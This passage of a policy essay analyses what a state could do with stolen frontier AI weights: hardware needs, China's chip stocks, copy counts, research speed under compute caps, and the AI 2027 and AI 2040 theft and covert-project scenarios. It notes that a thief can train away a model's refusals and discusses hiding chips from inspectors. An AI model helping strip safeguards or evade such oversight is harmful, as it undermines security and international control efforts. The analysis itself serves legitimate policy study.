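Chinese companies can also use American models for research without copying them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes MiniMax using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software development. Resellers that hide where their customers are therefore already provide some of the benefit of having the weights. But the developer can monitor this use, limit it or cut it off. A state with its own copy can run the model as much as its chips allow, without outsiders seeing what it is working on.

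### What the weights file leaves out

A weights file contains the finished model and little trace of how the developer made it. An expert could work out much of the model's structure from the names and sizes of the blocks of numbers in the file. The file does not contain the training data, the exercises and grading systems used to train the model to solve problems, or the records of failed experiments. It also lacks the software that runs the model efficiently on thousands of chips and the tools that let the model search files, write code and start experiments.

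The missing serving software would probably be a minor problem for China. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about a trillion weights, so at least one Chinese company already runs models of that size. The thief might still waste some computing power at first, especially on chips that the original developer never used. The model's programming tools are also fairly easy to replace, since customers can see which actions a model takes. A laboratory's private systems for managing research are harder to copy, but Chinese companies have their own, and the stolen model could help adapt them.

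The training methods and data matter more, because a state needs them to build a successor. Its copies of the stolen model would be doing research on a system without knowing how it was trained. They would have to work that out or apply their skills to China's own models and training code. A state that also stole the developer's research code would avoid much of this difficulty. An intruder who could reach the weights might well reach the code too, since developers generally protect it less strictly.

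A stolen model also comes without the developer's outer safeguards, including the filters that check customers' requests and the staff who investigate misuse. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but a thief can usually train that away.

### How far a thief could improve the model

A thief can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples to strengthen particular skills. This takes little computing power compared with the original training. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six operations for each weight and each token. For a model with a trillion weights and a set of examples as large as the one Epoch estimated for R1, one pass through the data would take:

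6 × 10^12 × 6.4 × 10^9 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than half the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban further training of an existing model, although a state that had signed would still need approval. Most large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Training by trial and error, where a grader rewards the model for solving hard problems, takes much more inference because the model has to make many attempts. It also needs good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, which the weights file does not include. China has fewer specialist suppliers of these than the US, according to CNAS. The stolen model could write some of the problems and grade answers to the easier ones.

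The state could also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can read the model's full reasoning, ask it as many questions as their chips allow, and be sure that nobody has altered the answers. This gets around every defense against distillation described above. Once one Chinese company's model had gained the stolen model's abilities, other companies could distill from it.

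Fine-tuning a stolen model works best for skills that the model already has in part, and careless training can damage its other abilities. A large general improvement normally requires training a new model, for which the thief needs many more chips, as well as methods and data that the weights do not include.

### How a stolen model loses value

If all sides keep developing better models, a stolen one soon becomes outdated. If China were seven months behind and both countries moved at the same pace, China's own developers would catch up with the stolen model seven months after the theft. The state would have to keep stealing new models to stay at the frontier.

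If a cap stopped American work, Chinese companies would no longer have new American models and discoveries to learn from, so the AI Futures Project expects them to need about a year to catch up. The table compares the two cases in months of progress at the pace before the cap. It assumes that China would close the gap at a steady rate and leaves out any improvements to the stolen model.

| Time since the theft | Racing: behind the best American model | Racing: compared with China's own best | US halted: behind the best American model | US halted: compared with China's own best |
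|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 7 ahead | 0 | 7 ahead |
| 3 months | 3 | 4 ahead | 0 | about 5 ahead |
| 6 months | 6 | 1 ahead | 0 | 3.5 ahead |
| 12 months | 12 | 5 behind | 0 | level |

If American companies halt development, the stolen model stays useful to China for about a year instead of seven months, and it matches the best American models for as long as the halt lasts. If an international agreement stopped China's own developers too, the stolen model would keep its full seven-month lead over their models until somebody broke the agreement or it ended.

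Partial limits would have an intermediate effect. Under the proposed nine-month wait, American models would keep improving, so the stolen model would slowly fall behind the newest ones and lose its research advantage after nine months.

A cap therefore raises the reward for a single successful theft. But it also leaves weaker models to steal, as the AI Futures Project points out. How much this helps depends on when the cap starts. The group recommends strong limits once AI can fully automate programming, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. A cap that started then would hold frontier models at about the level where many copies could do serious research. An earlier cap would leave a thief with a model that still needed a lot of human help.

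Time can also help the defenders. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies race with poor security, China could get superhuman AI soon after they do. Slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most. But security has to improve before the theft, since stolen weights would lose little value during a long halt.

A theft could also end a cap that only the US had adopted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Stolen weights would remove most of the lead in models, but not the lead in chips. Nobody has settled how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how far ahead the US would have to be. None of them had a clear answer.

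## The hardware needed to run a stolen model and the states that have it

A frontier model is far too large for one chip, so a state needs many chips to run stolen weights. The leading American developers keep the size of their models secret, so the best public guide to the hardware is Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights.

### Why one copy needs many linked chips

AMD (2026) puts the K3 file at about 1.56 terabytes, with most weights stored in four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the file takes 20 of them. That is four more than the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unregistered.

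Each conversation also needs memory. As a model works, the chips store intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes in Kimi K2.6, a smaller model with a trillion weights. An automated researcher with a large body of code and test results in view might need 128,000 tokens, or about 4.5 gigabytes. A thousand of these researchers would need nine times as much memory for their caches as for K2.6's weights. K3's newer design shrinks the cache but still needs this extra memory.

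The chips also have to read the weights and the conversation's cache from memory quickly, because they do this for each new token and it usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Spreading the model over more chips speeds this up by letting them fetch different parts at the same time. Reading in a new task takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic.

Chips that share the work of running a model have to exchange results, so they need fast links. K3 has 896 blocks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so each token sets off many small messages between chips. According to Epoch AI's (2026) comparison of Huawei and Nvidia hardware, each chip in a 72-chip Nvidia rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips outside it.

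Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on groups of 64 or more linked accelerators (AI chips). AMD got it running on eight of its newest chips, which have far more memory than an H100, but said that peak performance was not the aim. So K3 needs at least about eight large chips, and an operator would want 64 or more to run it efficiently.

One group of chips can serve many conversations at once because it fetches the weights only once per step, however many conversations share that step. In Epoch's simplified model of an Nvidia rack running K2.6, fetching the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and each extra conversation adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. That happens at around 870 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, or about 130 of 25,000 tokens. Beyond that point, adding conversations only slows them all down.

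An operator can also run fewer conversations so that each one runs faster. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes this trade-off for commercial services, which get the most out of each chip by serving many customers at once. A state could likewise run a hundred or more automated researchers on a single rack, and running only one would waste nearly all of the rack's capacity.

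### Moving a model to other chips

A state might not have the kind of chip the developer used. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Some American developers also use chips that are not sold in China, such as Google's.

The weights stay the same when engineers move a model to other chips, but much of the software has to change. They need fast implementations, called kernels, of the model's basic calculations for the new chip. They also have to decide which chips hold which experts, manage the caches, and check that the answers match the original. If the new chip doesn't support the developer's number format, they have to convert the weights too, which can reduce speed or accuracy. Moonshot reduced this problem by training K3 for simple four-bit and eight-bit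 formats that many chips support.

A model with an unfamiliar design takes more work to run, even on familiar chips. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 departs from convention almost everywhere that software like SGLang, the group's program for running large models, makes assumptions. LMSYS had adapted SGLang to run K3 by the day Moonshot released the weights, but it had help from Moonshot and Nvidia that a thief would not have.

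Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. A bad port can make a model run much more slowly, because the choice of inference software alone can change speed more than tenfold on identical hardware.

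Running a model is easier than training one, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models for users. Huawei is strongest at linking chips, which matters most here. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, six times Moonshot's recommended minimum, although each link is less than half as fast as Nvidia's. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is plausible.

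AI models can now do some of the porting. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work in the last stages of the model's development. The company also tested K3 on kernels for a non-Nvidia chip, giving it up to 24 hours. A stolen frontier model would probably be at least as good at this. I would guess that it would take weeks to get a stolen model running on Nvidia chips and some months to get it running well on Huawei's, but nobody has published a test of the Huawei case.

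### How many copies a given stock of chips could run

The number of automated researchers follows from four quantities:

working copies = chips × share in use × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per working copy

Epoch's estimates imply that K2.6 can write about 700 tokens a second per H100e when each request has 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for programming agents, and about 60 when each has 128,000. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, or 8.5 million H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e each. Epoch calculates that together they could write 6 billion tokens a second with the shorter input and 500 million with the longer one. Epoch adjusted its performance model to fit 111 real test runs, but even the largest of those used far fewer chips than a full rack.

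A stolen frontier model would probably be bigger than K2.6. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, compared with 32 billion for K2.6, and Moonshot charges 3.75 times as much for its output. Epoch's guesses about profit margins suggest a similar ratio between GPT-5.5 and K2.6. Dividing K2.6's throughput by 3.5 gives an estimate for the stolen model of 200 tokens a second per H100e on medium-length tasks and 17 on long ones.

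For the speed of each copy, Epoch uses 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest that customers accept. That is about two and a half times Forethought's ten words a second. The share in use is an assumption. Half is reasonable, because some chips will be broken or idle and a research project needs others for experiments. For 100,000 H100e and medium-length tasks:

100,000 × 0.5 × 200 ÷ 35 ≈ 290,000 copies

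| Computing power | Long tasks, frontier-size model | Medium tasks, frontier-size model | Medium tasks, K2.6-size model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 24,000 | 290,000 | 1 million |
| 500,000 H100e | 120,000 | 1.4 million | 5 million |
| 2.8 million H100e | 680,000 | 8 million | 28 million |

The results in each row differ by a factor of about 40, mostly because the tasks differ in length. The figures for long tasks are probably too low, because Epoch's calculation assumes the chips reprocess the whole input for every request. Moonshot reports that in programming work, over 90% of the input is already in its system's cache. Agents also write nothing while they wait for a test to finish, so the same chips could support more agents than the table shows.

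These figures assume Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Older chips with slower memory and links run fewer agents per H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the newer chips are much better suited to running agents. A state with older or badly ported chips might run half as many copies as the table shows, or fewer.

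In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running on one of its internal platforms. By the middle column, a state could run that many with about 10,500 H100e, or about 120,000 if all the tasks were long. The comparison is rough because the figure covers only one platform and Anthropic's agents probably don't write continuously. Still, a state with 100,000 H100e could probably run several times as many agents as Anthropic reported, using the newest model it had stolen.

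### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese organizations can use, wherever it is, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. By comparison, the leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100e worldwide.

| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
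| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers the number accurate only to within a factor of ten. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it at 660,000.

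The rented chips would be the least useful to a state with stolen weights. Many are in Southeast Asia, in data centers that American companies own or supply, such as a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The owner could cut off access, and a cap that bound American companies might cover their foreign data centers. Putting stolen weights there would also risk exposing the theft. ChinaTalk doubts that, given the distance, Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, although a reader objected that rules on moving Chinese user data abroad matter more. Distance matters little for running a finished model.

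Without the rented chips, about 1.8 million H100e remain. That fits Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which finds that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. Another reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a Chinese government speech that gave a national total of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the speech used 16-bit figures, that equals about 1.6 million H100e.

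The H100e is a poor measure of some of these chips. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power but fast memory. Measured by arithmetic power, they total only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add almost 1.3 million H100e to China's capacity for running a stolen model. China's older stock could therefore be more useful for running a stolen model than for training new ones.

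### How fast China's supply is growing

Epoch's median forecast is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). With the chips already in China, that would give the country about 2.7 million H100e at the end of the year, not counting new imports or chips from other Chinese makers. This is close to the bottom row of the table of copies, even without rented chips. Nvidia's output for the same year is about 23 million H100e, so China's share of the world total has probably fallen.

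Huawei may struggle to keep up that pace. Its 2026 production depends partly on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. If China increased its HBM production 18-fold, a very optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Huawei's chips compare better on memory speed, which matters more for generating long answers. Measured that way, Epoch's forecast for 2028 equals 2.8 million H100s.

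Imports could increase China's computing power much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the US allowed China to buy three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so the purchase would more than double the stock inside China. A government that expected to impose a cap would have a strong reason to decide whether to allow such sales first, because delivered chips are very hard to get back.

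### One project does not need the whole country's chips

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected that the US would have about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025. It argues that comparing national totals is a mistake, because the important question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the leading American ones. It judged that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American ones at the time, and might later reach 300,000 to 500,000 or more. CSIS expected that concentrating chips this way would fail in the long run, once training a single frontier model takes millions of them.

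CSIS was writing about training, but the argument is stronger for running a stolen model, because the state doesn't have to gather the chips in one place. Groups of 64 or a few hundred chips can each run copies without exchanging much data with other groups, so they could be in different cities. A mix of chips that would be impractical for training a frontier model could still run one. The state would need a single organization with authority over enough data centers, and sending the weights to each one would give other thieves more chances to steal them.

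A cap would make national totals even less important, since under the 70/25 split a company with a million H100e could use only 50,000 to improve its models. China already has a single site with more than that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100e in August 2026, up from 19,000 in mid-2025. Epoch expects about 104,000 by late December and 141,000 in early 2028.

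Horinger is only 7% as large as the biggest American data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger's 81,000 H100e would still support about 230,000 copies, based on the middle column of the table, or fewer if Huawei's chips fell short of their rated speed. A few American companies each working under the cap would have more in total, but they would be competing with each other, while a state project could pool everything it had.

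### How much a government could take, and how quickly

According to CSIS, China launched the National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to share computing capacity around the country, much as a grid shares electricity. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centers, 633 large data centers and 60 AI centers in 2023, a year into a related program to build data centers in the west of the country. But scheduling jobs across data centers is different from taking over their machines, and the official targets give little indication of how many AI chips are involved. CSIS converts the target of 300 exaflops to about 75,000 H100s, while Hanso gives the same target at 32-bit precision, which would take more than four million.

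The government would not need much of the total. A tenth of the 2.7 million H100e, or 270,000, could run about 770,000 copies, according to the middle column. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so the government would need only one company's cooperation to use the first 81,000.

If ChinaTalk's second estimate is right, using a much larger share would take computing power from the companies the government relies on to build China's own models, and from their customers. That estimate starts from what Chinese companies need, so it implies that China's chips are mostly in use. The government could reduce the disruption by running research copies when customers are asleep. Epoch notes that Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests that demand varies a good deal over the day.

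Moving the weights to a data center would take hours at most. A site that already runs large models on Nvidia chips would mainly need the new software, so the government could probably switch it over in weeks. The government could also take new chips as they leave the factory. At its 2026 pace, Huawei produces 100,000 H100e in about six weeks. Those chips would need a building with power and cooling, and each building at Horinger has taken about two years to go from a shell to full operation. Epoch allows three months to install the servers in a finished building.

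A government could therefore plausibly be running a stolen model on 100,000 H100-equivalents within a few months of the theft, mostly by displacing other users, and on several hundred thousand within a year. A national emergency might speed this up. Secrecy would slow it down, since the staff and customers of each data center that changes hands might notice.

### Other states

Epoch estimates that the US has 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The US government could use much of that computing power if it broke its own agreement, and it might not need to steal the weights.

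About 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the US and China, which would be about 3.6 million of 20 million H100e. Several other countries therefore probably contain enough chips to run a stolen model on a large scale (100,000 H100e, or half a percent of the world total). But their governments don't necessarily control those chips. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, some of it in data centers abroad. Malaysia could seize the cluster in Johor, but it would lose the suppliers' support and probably any chance of buying more chips.

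Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that smaller states can realistically run AI models on their own hardware. These states cannot train frontier models at the pace of the leaders, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such systems and the cost of training at the frontier grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. Stolen weights would let smaller states skip the training.

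Some of these states also have a motive to steal a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models and negotiated guarantees of access as protection against such cutoffs. A government less concerned about its relations with Washington might prefer to steal the weights.

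Few states have the motive, the hackers and the chips. North Korea and Russia have capable hackers, but neither is known to have enough AI chips. Rich countries in Europe, Asia and the Gulf can pay for the hardware, but they buy nearly all of it from American companies and would lose a lot if the US found out about the theft. A large project also needs people who can operate thousands of linked chips and adapt an unfamiliar model, and they are scarce outside the US and China.

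Many countries could afford a smaller project. Matching Anthropic's 30,000 agents might take 10,500 H100e, or about 4,200 Blackwell chips. At the $40,000 per chip that Epoch assumes, these would cost roughly $170 million, plus the cost of the building and power. A project this size would be a small threat to a cap that still let each American company use 50,000 H100e for research, but under a complete pause it could be one of the larger research projects still running.

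## How fast an uncapped state project could advance

A state that runs 290,000 copies of a stolen model gets less than 290,000 researchers' worth of progress, because research also needs experiments, which compete with the copies for the same chips, and because any large group of researchers wastes some effort. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

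### How thinking and experiments combine

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this function for AI research:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many copies of the AI. K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the thinking labor. F combines K and L into one quantity of research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for waste from parallel work. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5.

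Once AI does the research, the labor term L consists mostly of running copies of the AI rather than people, so it grows whenever A does. How much labor each copy supplies is very uncertain. If each worked as well as an expert, the 290,000 copies that 100,000 H100e could support would amount to far more researchers than any laboratory employs. But on Forethought's pessimistic assumption that ten million early copies match a few thousand experts, the 290,000 would match about a hundred.

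The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily research labor and computing power can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and laboratories respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. When it is above 1, enough research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but when it is below 1, progress reaches a ceiling that only more computing power can raise.

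This matters for theft because stolen weights improve a state's thinking labor but give it no extra chips for experiments. The table shows how much faster research would go if thinking labor grew but experiments did not. It uses a simple version of the function in which both inputs count equally at the start and λ is 1.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking labor | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
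| 1 | 3.2 times faster | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The elasticity also affects whether software progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, such an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which existing evidence neither establishes nor rules out. If it is below 1, an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. A fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

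### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that AI contributed no research labor before 2025 and asked how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

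Much of the data is rough. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and do not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came partly from company accounts and partly from job postings and salary websites. Research computing power was estimated by assuming that every company spent a third as much on research as on training every year, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

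One study that used raw computing power as the input estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the study instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in the study's model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinkers would add nothing without extra experiments.

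The two estimates differ so much because one uses the price of a computing operation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so many more of them that wages fell as a share of their spending, as would happen if computing power could easily replace labor. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if they had no substitute.

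Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the raw-compute and experiment versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The experiment version has a more basic problem, because they set research computing power at a third of training computing power, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. The regression also uses training computing power to explain a quantity that they calculated from training computing power, so its near-perfect fit (98% of the variation) is weak evidence for the estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training computing power changed over time.

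### When computing power starts to bind

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from estimates that the elasticity of substitution between labor and physical capital in the rest of the economy is roughly 0.45 to 0.87. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by 2 to 100 times. Epoch AI had used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end before algorithms became ten times more efficient.

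Forethought thinks these figures understate how far AI researchers could get. Economists measured the elasticity in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, but automated research could raise that ratio by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, probably because firms reorganize to use whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganize in days or weeks.

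The economic estimates also account for more workers but not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher at a company from the level of its median employee to that of its best would speed up progress sixfold. A state could therefore benefit as much from a stolen model being better than its own as from the number of copies it runs.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought argues against the objection that only near-frontier experiments matter. It says the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power over the past ten years, so the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. If that is right, Whitfill and Wu are also wrong to assume that the number of such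 experiments is constant.

Forethought's best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. It argues that the difference within this range is minor until thinking labor has grown about 100,000-fold, though by its own formula the gap is already threefold after a 1,000-fold increase. It estimates a 10 to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. ("Effective" compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

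In the first months after a theft, a state would be at the start of this process, where the ceiling matters least. China's chips would also suit the work better if reasoning can replace experiments, because its large stock of H20s is good at inference but poor at training.

### Dividing the work among many copies

A state can use hundreds of thousands of copies only if it can give them different things to do. Most models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that today's tools limit how many researchers can usefully work on a problem at once.

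Some steps in a training run have to follow others, so adding chips allows more runs side by side but does not make any single run finish sooner. Only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten a run. A state with slower chips would therefore be unable to make up for their speed by adding more of them.

Coordination is the other difficulty. The copies have to make plans that do not overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. AI researchers should be better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time gain. After that, progress depends on how fast the tools for dividing work improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, an explosion happens as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers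 grows, but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. A state with its own models could reduce this problem by using them alongside the stolen one.

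Nobody has measured how many AI researchers a project can use before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. A low number would favor a state with few chips over a company with many, because the company's additional researchers would mostly repeat each other's work.

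### Capped companies against an uncapped state

Suppose a state outside the cap has an eighth of the world's AI computing power and puts half of it into AI research, including both running copies of the model and running experiments. Everyone else follows the 70/25/5 split described earlier, uses the full 5% allowance for capabilities, and has chips as good as the state's.

State: 12.5% × 50% = 6.25% of world computing power

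Capped rest of the world: 87.5% × 5% ≈ 4.4%

The state would put about 1.4 times as much into research as all the capped companies combined. But if published safety research counts as another 5%, as AI Futures Project assumes, the rest of the world has the equivalent of 8.8% and stays ahead of the state.

The spillover helps the state too, though, because a foreign government can read what the companies publish. If it could use that work as well as the companies could, it would have the equivalent of about 10.6% to their 8.8%. The AI Futures Project recognizes a version of this problem and favors publishing all AI research only under an international agreement, partly because the US would otherwise be the only country giving away its algorithms.

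Without any spillover, a state breaks even with one eleventh of the world's computing power. In ChinaTalk's count, China had about a seventh including rented foreign chips, and almost exactly one eleventh without them. Its share has probably fallen since. Adding Huawei's expected output to China's stock gives perhaps 5 million H100e at the start of 2029, when the AI Futures Project expects a world total of about 200 million. The table applies the same method to that case and to a covert project of 500,000 H100e, which has no customers and so puts all its computing power into research.

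| Case | State's research compute | Capped rest, 5% | Capped rest with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of world compute, half on research | 6.25% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| 5 million of 200 million H100e, half on research | 1.25% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Covert, 500,000 of 200 million H100e, all on research | 0.25% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The covert project would have a twentieth of the capped companies' combined research compute. If it also absorbed their published safety work, it would have the equivalent of about half of that compute. Adding these shares is crude, because the project would still have to read the published results and build on them, but it shows how much a small project's speed depends on what others publish.

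The companies would also work separately. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, an average of 14% each. A developer of that size could put about 0.7% of the world total into capabilities research. Compared with that developer, China with 5 million H100e would have nearly twice as much computing power for research, and the covert project would have about a third as much.

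### The theft in *AI 2027*

The shares in the first row are close to those in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known month-by-month scenario about a theft. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. By mid-2026 almost half of that, or about 6% of the world total, is used by a national project under a fictional company called DeepCent.

In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of algorithmic progress at its fictional American developer, OpenBrain. An AI system that watches network traffic notices the transfer too late to stop it. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because by then China has moved 40% of its computing power to an isolated, heavily guarded site.

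AI 2027 is a scenario, not evidence that such a theft would work. Its numbers are assumptions, and China's real share of computing power is now probably nearer 6% than the scenario's 12%. The scenario also has no compute cap when the theft happens. OpenBrain has a stronger model, Agent-3, the following month, so the stolen model falls behind much sooner than it would have under a cap.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

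The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since modeled a harder case for a state, in which it signs an agreement and cheats. In *AI 2040*, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the US and China agree to keep AI chips in data centers that both can inspect and delay superintelligence until 2040. John Halstead led the modeling of covert projects, according to Timewell (2026).

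In the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips, around one-thirtieth of what leading laboratories had before the deal. The group's best guess is that such a project would have a roughly 10% chance of reaching, undetected and before 2040, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group thinks the agreement is much more likely to fail in other ways, and gives it about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then.

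The world total of 200 million H100e looks reasonable or a little low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total above 15 million in January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25 times a year, which would turn 15 million into about 170 million in three years. Epoch AI measured growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would give well over 500 million in the same three years.

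The covert stock is harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project estimated that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (200,000 to 2.8 million H100e) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. Before the group allowed for detection, its median was 1.5 million H100e, three times the amount in the scenario. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the Astral Codex Ten blogger, who wrote some of the scenario, says that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the cheating state held all of the remaining 1.5%, it would have 3 million H100e. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

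Past smuggling suggests that 500,000 H100e is achievable. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, and indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. But Chinese companies bought most of these chips for their own use, and a government would have to take them without anyone noticing. The chips will also be several years old by 2029. A secret project that lasts a decade will lose chips to failures and may struggle to replace them.

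### What 30 times less computing power means in years

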